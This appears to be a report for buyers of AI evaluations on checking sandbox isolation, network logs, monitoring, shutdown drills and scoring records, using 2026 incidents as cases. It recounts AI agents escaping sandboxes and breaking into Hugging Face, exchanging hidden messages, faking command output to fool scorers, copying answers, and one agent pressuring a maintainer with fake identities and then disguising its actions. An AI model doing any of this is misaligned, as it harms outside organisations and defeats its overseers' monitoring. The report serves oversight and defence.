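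Checking the effective policy of each environment avoids most of these problems, because a misconfigured firewall affects every run behind it, whether or not the model does anything harmful. Suppose the 141,006 runs had used 300 environments, and one had been left open by mistake. An accurate export of the rules for all 300 would reveal the fault even if no model had ever used the connection. A buyer could review 300 short lists of rules in a few days, using a simple script for much of the work.

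The network rules may change between batches of runs, so the vendor has to supply every version in force during the evaluation. This is a practical concern because Irregular says its simulation experiments often use different parameters. Correct rules also don't exclude an escape like the one in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, where a list of intended restrictions could have looked sound. A connection log from a gateway outside the sandbox would have been more likely to record the traffic.

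For a buyer who can get only one kind of evidence, the network policy in force in each environment is more useful than a sample of transcripts. A vendor should supply both the policy and the connection log if it can. The buyer can then ask for the transcripts of any runs with unexpected connections.

### What egress records cannot show

The most troublesome gap in these records is traffic through permitted services. If the policy allows a code-hosting site, the log will show that a run connected to it, but may not show whether the model downloaded a routine tool or a published solution to the exercise. Some services also fetch pages from other sites for the user, and the log then names only the permitted service. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an evaluation on live web pages, so the connection could have looked ordinary. A shorter list of permitted destinations reduces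 this problem. Engadget reports that Anthropic has moved some evaluations to offline versions and heavily restricted some of its internet tools.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a connection log typically shows the destination and the amount of data but not the content. A proxy can decrypt the traffic if the operator sets the sandbox's machines to trust it. To do this, the proxy has to replace each website's security certificate with its own, which can change how the model behaves. Mythos 5 treated unfamiliar but genuine certificates as evidence that it was in a simulation. A model that detects replaced certificates could draw the same conclusion with better reason.

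If a logging program crashes for two hours, the record for that period is empty, just as it would be if there had been no traffic. Tamper-evident logs can reveal deleted entries, but they cannot recover traffic that was never recorded.

An egress record can't show whether a connection changed the score. A model may connect to a website and learn nothing useful, or it may find the answer and submit it a minute later. To find out, the buyer has to compare the time of the connection with the transcript and the submitted flag, or ask the vendor to repeat the exercise with the connection closed.

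The size of the effect depends on which score the buyer cares about. Even if all six affected runs had wrongly counted as successes, the average over 141,006 runs would have risen by 0.004 percentage points. But if four of an exercise's ten runs were affected, its score could be wrong by up to 40 percentage points. The count of six also covers only runs that ended in unauthorised access to someone's systems. A run in which the model looked up an answer would harm nobody but could distort a score just as much, and Anthropic's July account gives no figure for such runs.

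### What outsiders can reconstruct

When a vendor doesn't supply its records, outsiders can sometimes work out part of what happened from traces left elsewhere. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) describe a 48-hour investigation at Asymmetric Security, a security company. They used only publicly available data to examine reported activity by OpenAI agents between March and September.

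The agents had used public web services to get around the limits of their sandbox, and some of those services keep searchable reports of the requests they receive. The team used these reports, web archives and a preserved message from a public wiki to establish that agents had reached pre-production systems, which organisations use to test a website before releasing it. One belonged to an Australian government health agency. The team also found attempts to locate exposed configuration files, and probes of a wider set of websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

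Outsiders recovered this much in two days without the developer's help, so a vendor can't assume its omissions will stay hidden. However, they could see only what third parties had happened to keep. Majid and colleagues report that they could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible. They found several attempted intrusions but could not confirm that these had succeeded. They also had to infer the agents' original task from the searches, and describe it only as possibly part of an evaluation.

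The same limits apply to anyone who works from public traces. A trace can prove that a connection happened, but a sandbox may have been open even if no trace is found. Traces also rarely identify the run, so a buyer usually can't use them to decide which published score to doubt. Only the organisations that operated the sandbox and the model are likely to have records showing whether the sandbox was closed and which run made a connection.

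### A request the vendor can answer

Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* advises organisations that are vetting AI vendors to ask how those vendors scope network access during evaluations. A general question like that will often get a general answer. A buyer who wants records could write:

> For every run behind the hacking score in your system card, please give us the run identifier, the environment, and the start and end times. For each environment, please export the firewall rules in force during that period, with the time of every change. Please list all outbound connections and name lookups, allowed and blocked, with the time, destination, amount of data and run identifier. Please tell us where you captured these logs, who reviewed them and when, and how you know they are complete. Please keep the originals for at least twelve months after publication,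 and mark anything you redact.

The traffic records should begin when the operator built the environment, not when the first counted run started, because a rule changed during set-up may still have applied later. The run identifiers should include failed, abandoned and repeated runs. Otherwise, the vendor could leave out a run with an unexpected connection because it didn't contribute to the published score.

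Records of blocked connections are useful because they show that the firewall and the log were both working at the time. Software often tries to check for updates, and models in hacking exercises try many things, so thousands of runs without a single blocked attempt would be surprising. It's more likely that the operator wasn't logging blocked traffic or that the firewall wasn't blocking any.

Simple checks can show whether the log is complete. The number of runs in the log should match the number used to calculate the score, with any difference explained. The operator can make a harmless test connection from each environment at regular intervals, so that a missing entry reveals a gap in logging. It can also compare the total amount of data in the log with the cloud provider's independent measurement. These checks would catch most accidental losses, but they wouldn't stop a determined vendor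 from inventing records.

A full log for thousands of runs may be too large for a buyer to use. A table with one row for each destination in each environment is usually enough to start with, as long as the vendor keeps the full logs and will supply the entries behind any row on request.

Twelve months is a reasonable minimum for keeping network logs. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so an operator that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left from the incident to check. If a developer still cites an old score in its sales material, the logs for that score should be kept until the developer stops citing it.

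Some redactions are reasonable. Anthropic withheld most of the July transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and a log could expose the same organisations. It may also contain passwords, access keys or details that would reveal the solution to an exercise. The vendor can replace each sensitive destination with a consistent label, such as "outside company 1", so the buyer can still count the connections and see which runs made them. Times, run identifiers, amounts of data and whether each connection was allowed or blocked rarely need protection. If the vendor removes those too, the buyer can no longer tell whether the sandbox was closed.

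## Tests of whether the sandbox holds

An egress record lists the connections a model made during a run, but not the ones it could have made if it had tried harder. Someone has to test the sandbox to find those, and a test that catches careless mistakes can miss a weakness that only a skilled attacker could use.

In the evaluations that Irregular built for Anthropic, the path to the internet was open by mistake. A program inside the sandbox could have detected this in seconds by trying to load a public website. A closed path is harder to test, because a capable model may break through it using a flaw the operator doesn't know about. The same program would fail to load the website and miss that flaw. SC Media warns against treating the two kinds of failure as the same, and buyers have a practical reason to separate them, since each needs its own test.

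### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent later found a way around them. A simple connection check would probably have been blocked too, so the sandbox would have passed despite the flaws.

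An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, but without its usual classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems can fall by more than 99% when a model has the harness and instructions of OpenAI's coding product. The incident therefore shows little about how the product behaves, though it is strong evidence about the test environment.

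OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier but missed or failed to act on the warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the package service | An internal team noticed some disallowed access at around this time |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the service | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary |
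| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | Took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service | Nothing until July 19 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | Stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

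A quick test is weak evidence that a sandbox repair worked. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so a similar test would have passed the July repair. Agents got through about 35 hours later.

The sandboxes also failed to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack. A test that looks only for routes to the internet would miss such a channel, so the tester should also try to reach another run's sandbox from inside one, or leave a message for it.

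### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR agree that the benchmark was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI's report also mentions another benchmark, CyberGym, because agents downloaded private CyberGym files from Hugging Face, but the agents that METR investigated were working on ExploitGym tasks.

Accounts differ on the purpose of the agents' attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still wrote in August that they were trying to find solutions online. METR read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents, and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

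METR's explanation fits the order of events better than the answer-key explanation does. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026) puts this at four hours. An answer key would have added little after that. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for details of that check. Some agents probably did want answers at first, since OpenAI records requests for exercise material on July 8. The public record has also moved away from the answer-key explanation. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes an edit, apparently to Hugging Face's account, that replaced stronger answer-key language with a statement about apparent connections.

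METR adds that OpenAI never switched on the check the agents anticipated, so a flag obtained by cheating would have passed. Even if the sandbox held, a buyer who sees an ExploitGym score should ask whether the scorer checked how the agent got the flag as well as the flag itself.

A buyer can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI's sandbox is now sound, because OpenAI and METR agreed that the effectiveness of safeguards and the planned repairs were outside the investigation.

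### Checks before a run

After its own incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including verifying before every evaluation that the sandbox is isolated. Anthropic doesn't say how to verify this. Someone who only reads the configuration file may repeat the original mistake, so a buyer should ask for connection attempts from inside the sandbox, using the same machines and permissions that the model will have.

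A useful check tries to reach a website by name, connect to a numeric address, look up a name through an outside server, and reach another run's sandbox. All of these attempts should fail. The check also tries the one connection the policy permits, which should succeed. Without that step, a broken checking program would look the same as a sealed sandbox. An open route is usually open every time, so a tester needs to try each route only once in each environment, and again whenever the settings change.

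Finding weaknesses that a model could exploit to escape takes more work. Anthropic asks partners to have the tested model look for them in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should supervise closely, and the model should stop and report if it succeeds. The sandbox should have no internet access during these attempts and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only to another closed environment. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may include thousands of runs.

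The tested model is a sensible choice of attacker because it is the one the sandbox has to contain. But a model with safety training may decline to attack or make a half-hearted attempt, and the log will contain a failure that isn't evidence of the sandbox's strength. A vendor should report how many attempts the model seriously pursued.

The tasks need checking too. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each one is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way to succeed. OpenAI's findings on the Hugging Face incident support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

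Some of the 198 tasks that no model has solved may be very hard rather than impossible. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited, and ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be unsolvable. The best evidence that a task can be solved is a working solution that someone has run in the same environment. A vendor can leave out tasks that lack one or report them separately. This makes the score easier to interpret, since a model that solves 70% of all 898 tasks has solved 90% of the 700 that at least one model has solved.

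Buyers can also ask whether the tester checked that no fictional target shares its name with a real organisation. CyberScoop reports that Irregular, in its blog post about the incidents, said it normally makes this check and blamed human oversight for the case it missed. Searching for the exact name isn't enough, because one model began targeting a site with a similar name after finding credentials for it online. Test designers can avoid most of the problem by using web addresses that end in ".test", which internet naming rules prevent anyone from registering. Anthropic's practices ask for every prompt to state which targets are in scope, but they don't include a check on target names, so buyers have to ask about it separately.

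### Monitoring and shutdown during a run

Because tests can miss a weakness, a vendor also needs a way to notice an escape and stop it. Anthropic asks evaluators to continuously check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. Anthropic's own monitor blocks out-of-scope actions before they run.

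Network traffic matters because a model can interfere with the other evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real result of a command with a false one. These were small experiments that seemed intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two may be describing different logs, but a buyer should prefer a monitor that also records traffic from outside the sandbox.

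An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. Responders traced the June 27 alert to the right evaluation, but the run continued. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have caught the July activity more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning exactly what the monitor needed to catch.

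A vendor can produce better evidence by planting harmless violations and recording how many the monitor catches and how long each run takes to stop. A buyer can ask for the date and result of the latest test. The buyer can also ask who can stop a run at night and whether that person needs permission.

Shutting down an evaluation completely can take days. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym evaluations on July 20. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work using the main model's family, but they found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A shutdown drill can expose such gaps before an incident. The vendor should record when the drill began, when the last process stopped and whether anything kept running. The drill should also test whether staff can cut off the agents' credentials and preserve the logs, since turning off a machine may destroy the evidence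 on it.

### How the guidance compares

Government agencies have started to publish similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on November 12, covers higher-risk tests in which a model can run code, can reach a network or has reduced safeguards. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices on October 16. The table's US entries come from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, and its Australian entries come from the guidance's summary and four key actions.

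| Check | Anthropic, August | US agencies, October | Australia, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation before a run | Verify before every evaluation | Validate permitted destinations and other containment before restarting agents after an incident | Not a key action |
| Attempts to break out | The tested model tries, under supervision | People and AI systems attack the controls before use | Model how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access |
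| Solvable tasks | Confirm for every task | Not in the reported practices | Not a key action |
| Real target names | No check listed | Not in the reported practices | Not a key action |
| Monitoring | Continuous; violations end the run | Attack the monitors; plant decoys that reveal an escape | Covered in general terms |
| Shutdown | The monitor ends the run; no drill listed | Set shutdown policies; validate the mechanism before a restart | Test emergency shutdown |

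Anthropic's practices are the most useful on individual evaluations, but they leave out shutdown drills, which the Australian guidance includes. A vendor that says it "follows the guidance" may therefore have skipped a check that matters to the buyer, so it should list the checks it carried out.

The UK's AISI published an update on October 1 about security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remains. A buyer relying on an AISI result should ask which of those changes were in place when the evaluation ran.

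This guidance is not evidence about a particular run, and neither is a vendor's commitment to verify isolation. The vendor needs to produce the output of the check, with a date and the environment's identifier.

### What a passed test proves

Suppose a model makes *n* independent attempts to escape and every one fails. If the true chance of escape is *p* per attempt, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

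(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts without an escape | 95% upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes this allows in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Up to about 1,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | Up to about 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to about 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

A sandbox with a 1% escape rate would get through 300 test attempts without an escape one time in 20. The true rate after such a result may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from a few in a thousand. Large evaluations have enough runs for that difference to matter. METR reports that OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so a 1% escape rate would have meant hundreds of escapes.

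The bound applies only to the model that made the attempts. A stronger model may find a flaw that the tested one would miss in any number of attempts. Models of similar size can also behave differently. OpenAI describes its internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the research model played a much larger part in the incident. Behaviour can also change between releases. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A vendor should therefore repeat its escape tests for each new model, including a version of the same size with different training.

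The attempts also have to be independent. If a model tries the same ten ideas in the same order each time, the tester may learn little more from 300 attempts than from one. If the 300 attempts are really 30 approaches, each repeated ten times with the same result, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%. Testers can vary the instructions, the starting point and the tools, but they can't easily prove that the attempts are independent.

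Runs in the real evaluation may not be independent of one another. At OpenAI, an agent that found a useful technique or credential could pass it to hundreds of others. A test of lone agents doesn't show the most a group can do, because one agent's success can spread to the rest. If the sandbox relies on keeping agents apart, the vendor should also test a group of agents that have a way to communicate.

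Test length matters for a similar reason. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message exchange when they could reason more, so three hundred one-hour attempts are poor evidence about evaluation runs that last a day.

The count of failed escape attempts restarts after each repair to the sandbox. If a model escapes on its 40th attempt and the vendor fixes the flaw, the 39 earlier failed attempts don't count towards the bound for the repaired sandbox. The vendor should still report them, along with the escape. Otherwise it could keep testing and repairing, then publish only the final series, which had no escapes. A buyer wouldn't know how many flaws the vendor had found before then, and a large number would suggest that more remain.

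A series of attempts with no escapes is still useful evidence. Three hundred serious attempts have about a 95% chance of exposing a weakness that works once in a hundred attempts, but only about a 26% chance of exposing one that works once in a thousand. A buyer should therefore read "the model could not escape" as "this model did not escape in these attempts", and ask how many attempts there were.

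### Grading sandboxes on a common scale

Buyers comparing vendors might prefer a grade to a pile of test results. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes one attempt, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

- separation from the host machine
- limits on computing resources
- access to files
- access to the network
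- handling of credentials
- control over what actions an agent may take
- logging

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing enforces the restriction, and a 1 means the agent can ignore it. At 2, software enforces the restriction but an operator could change it. At 3, the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. A 4 means the protected resource isn't in the sandbox at all, so a sandbox with no network device would score 4 for its network. A separate score measures how finely each layer can set its restrictions. The project has scored 26 products and provides a program for checking the claims against a real sandbox.

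The article's author is the chief executive of Coder, which sells environments where developers and AI agents write code. He argues that the incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Coder stands to gain if buyers see sandbox quality as the main problem, but OpenAI's repairs give his argument some support, since the company removed the package service from the research environment and added independent layers of network control. He doesn't say who wrote the taxonomy, so a buyer should find out whether they sell any of the products they score.

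When he tried to grade OpenAI's environment from public information, he could score only some of the layers. He gave the network a 2 and credentials a 0 or 1. Control over actions also got a 0 or 1, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards to measure what the model could do. OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough at the time for him to grade the separation from the host, the resource limits or file access. The exercise is mainly useful for identifying questions that a vendor hasn't answered.

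The scale treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, but agents broke through OpenAI's network boundary, which was a 2 on the author's reading. A threshold that is adequate for an ordinary coding assistant may be too low for a frontier model trained to find new vulnerabilities.

The taxonomy also overstates how secure combined products are. It takes the highest score at each layer, although a second product may open a route around the first. In OpenAI's case, the route out went through a service meant to make direct internet access unnecessary.

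The taxonomy has two further gaps, which its author acknowledges. It doesn't score what happens after containment fails, or how quickly an alert reaches a person. Nearly all of its product scores also come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, so for now most grades describe only the intended set-up. A vendor that quotes a grade should say who ran the checking program, on which environment and when.

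### When a test needs the internet

All this assumes the sandbox should be closed, but Irregular thinks a closed sandbox would make some tests unrealistic. A model that can look up a newly published vulnerability or download a tool may succeed at an attack it would fail offline. An offline score could therefore make the model look safer than it will be after release.

The argument is reasonable, even though Irregular has a commercial interest in selling realistic tests. But it doesn't excuse the incidents in Irregular's own environments, where nobody meant to provide the connection. It also doesn't show that a test needs the whole internet. Saved copies of documentation and software may be enough for many exercises. They are less suitable when the test measures how well a model finds information, or when the operator can't predict what the model will need.

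Anthropic's practices allow exceptions, and it works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which a model goes out of scope. The US agencies recommend limiting traffic to a strict list of permitted destinations, through a monitored gateway. In May, OpenAI agents that had permitted web access for unrelated work used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A policy that only lists websites may therefore be too loose, and should also say whether agents can upload, publish or log in.

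If a vendor can't offer isolation, a buyer should ask for evidence that the vendor controlled the access:

- the permitted destinations and actions, with the reason the test needed each one
- the gateway's log of every connection, matched to runs
- the results of attempts to reach destinations that were not permitted
- the number of planted violations that the monitor caught, and the time it took to stop each run
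- the credentials available to the model, and how quickly staff could revoke them

The same arithmetic applies to the monitor. If it catches all of 60 independent planted violations, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still about 5%. That bound is too low if the planted violations are more obvious than real ones, so people who didn't build the monitor should design the planted ones.

If the model had internet access during an exercise, the vendor should say so when it publishes the score and explain how it checked for copied answers. It shouldn't average the score with results from closed environments. If the exercise also works offline, running it both ways would show how much internet access contributed to the score.

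## Records of how each run was configured and scored

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same tasks in equally secure sandboxes and publish very different scores because they chose different prompts, tools or scoring rules. The table lists the main conditions, other than isolation, that can change a result.

| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Further training can raise or lower a score, and an evaluator may have tested a version that the developer doesn't sell |
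| Safeguard configuration | Classifiers and refusals lower scores on hacking and other dangerous tasks |
| Prompt | Unclear instructions cause failures, and a prompt that makes a task look impossible can push a model towards breaking the rules |
| Tools and harness | A model that can run code, or remember its earlier reasoning, may solve tasks it would otherwise fail |
| Time and token budget | More time and more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) usually raise the score |
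| Number of attempts | The best of several attempts scores higher than the average attempt |
| Scoring rule | A lenient rule may accept a copied answer that a strict one rejects |
| Excluded runs | Leaving out failures raises the score: 45 successes in 100 runs is 45%, but 50% if the evaluator drops ten runs that crashed |

A buyer can't always correct for these conditions one at a time, because the effect of one may depend on another.

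### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares a model's performance with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, a feature called compaction.

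| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores are 37 percentage points apart, but they come from different effort settings. At high effort in both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the adapter, so a buyer can learn little from the effort setting without also knowing the harness.

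TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but it is 55 points rather than 92. The opening of OpenAI's launch page gives the 99.9% without naming the harness.

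OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product use both settings, so OpenAI recommends that evaluations use them too. ARC Prize wants a common interface to compare models from different providers, and now plans to publish both scores with labels.

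OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound for buyers of those two products. A buyer whose own software discards the model's reasoning after each step may see performance closer to the lower score. The Standard result is more useful for choosing between vendors, at least until each vendor has a score with its own preferred settings.

### One model, three time horizons

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

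| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

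The rule also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked far ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. A vendor that quotes 11.3 hours without this warning makes the result look much more reliable than it is.

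METR's standard rule may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks honestly. It may also overrate a model, because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, but it thinks prompts and task wording can influence the rate. A cheating rate therefore needs the same record of conditions as any other score.

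### Which record separates 52%, 56.5% and 60%?

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and the grader marks 60 answers correct. The model fetched eight of those correct answers from outside the test. An evaluator could report any of three scores.

| Treatment of the eight tasks | Calculation | Score | What the score assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 52 ÷ 100 | 52% | Without outside help, the model would have solved none of them |
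| Discard | 52 ÷ 92 | 56.5% | It would have solved them as often as the other tasks |
| Let them stand | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | It would have solved them all |

A model may look up answers mainly when a task is hard, in which case the 56.5% score from discarding the eight tasks is probably still too high. Repeating those tasks with the outside source closed would measure how the model performs on them without looking up answers, rather than leaving it to be assumed.

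The choice can reverse a comparison between vendors. A rival model that solves 55 of the same tasks without outside help would rank lower if the published score is 60%, but higher if it is 52%.

A buyer who sees only the score and the number of tasks might notice that tasks were discarded, because the total falls to 92. The other two scores both use a total of 100, so the buyer could not detect the copied answers from them. A scoring log with an entry for every task, summarised here, distinguishes all three.

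| Tasks | Grader's original result | Source of the answer | Final treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Correct | No outside source found | Success |
| 8 | Correct | Fetched from outside | Failure, discarded or success |
| 40 | Incorrect | No outside source found | Failure |

The final column shows which rule the evaluator used. The source column matters just as much, because an evaluator that never looked for copied answers would record 60 ordinary successes. An automatic grader that only compares answers can't fill in the source column, so someone has to check the transcripts. The egress record can show which ones to read first.

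The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved Cybench hacking challenges in three instances by finding solutions online, and that OpenAI's o3 did so in one. On a software benchmark, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed, but in two instances o3 used it to read a later version of the code it was supposed to fix.

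Agents can copy answers even on a closed network. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file inside the test environment, which a record of outbound network traffic would not show. CAISI searched transcripts with an AI tool and had people confirm the successful cases, but it warns that the tool can miss some. It encourages evaluators to describe their review methods when they report results, which lets a buyer tell whether an evaluator found no copied answers or didn't look for them.

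The simplest solution is to publish all three scores, which the evaluator can calculate from just the counts of 52, 8 and 40. NIST also suggests standardising what agents may and may not use for each benchmark. It is unreasonable to penalise a model for looking something up if one evaluator permits it and another doesn't say.

### The fields of a run record

SC Media's October 2026 column lists what an evaluator should record for each run so that, if the evaluator later discovers a fault, the records show whether that run used the faulty configuration. A buyer also needs the prompt, the budget and the scoring method to interpret the score. The table adds these, with entries from an imaginary hacking run.

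| Field | Example | On SC Media's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier and purpose | Run 0417, final test | No |
| Date and time | March 12, 09:14 to 15:02 | Date only |
| Harness or environment version | Harness 3.2, environment template 14 | Yes |
| Intended network policy | Closed except for the model's interface | No |
| Effective network policy | Same as intended; isolation test passed at 09:10 | Yes |
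| Targets | Three simulated servers | Yes |
| Tenancy mode (whether customers share the environment) | Separate machines, shared logging service | Yes |
| Model version and provider | Exact version identifier, developer's own servers | Model configuration only |
| Safeguard configuration | Classifiers off, safety training unchanged | Yes |
| Task and prompt versions | Task 31, version 2; prompt, version 5 | No |
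| Tools and credentials | Command line; one low-privilege account | No |
| Settings and budget | High reasoning effort, eight hours, two million tokens | No |
| Attempt number | Three of five | No |
| Reason the run ended | Model submitted an answer | No |
| Grader version and original result | Grader 1.4, correct | No |
| Final treatment and reason | Failure, answer copied from a file left in the test environment | No |
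| Identifier for retained evidence | Location of the transcript and network logs | Yes |

The intended and effective policies need separate entries. The effective policy was an open connection in both the Irregular incidents and the UK AISI incident, and only the intended policy shows that one connection was opened by mistake and the other deliberately.

The purpose of each run matters because evaluators often adjust prompts and settings before the final test. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends labelling debugging, development and final runs. It also tells evaluators not to adjust the set-up on the tasks they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. If an evaluator tunes a prompt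 on the same tasks it uses for the reported score, that score will probably overestimate how well the model does on new tasks.

The harness should write as much of the record as possible during the run. SC Media describes evaluators changing a configuration without keeping a lasting record of which jobs used it, and this may be impossible to reconstruct months later. People will still have to enter some fields, such as the reason for rejecting an answer. These entries should include the reviewer's name or role and should not overwrite the grader's original result.

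For a large evaluation, the record can be a spreadsheet with one row per run. A buyer could compare average scores across harness versions, or check whether the excluded runs were mostly failures. The vendor can redact confidential prompts and target names without affecting either check. Buyers may need a contractual right to the full spreadsheet, but even a summary by configuration is more informative than a single score.

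### What the UK institute's 122 runs say about a product

In July 2026, UK AISI compared an existing simulated network with a new one by giving seven models a hacking challenge. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
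|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

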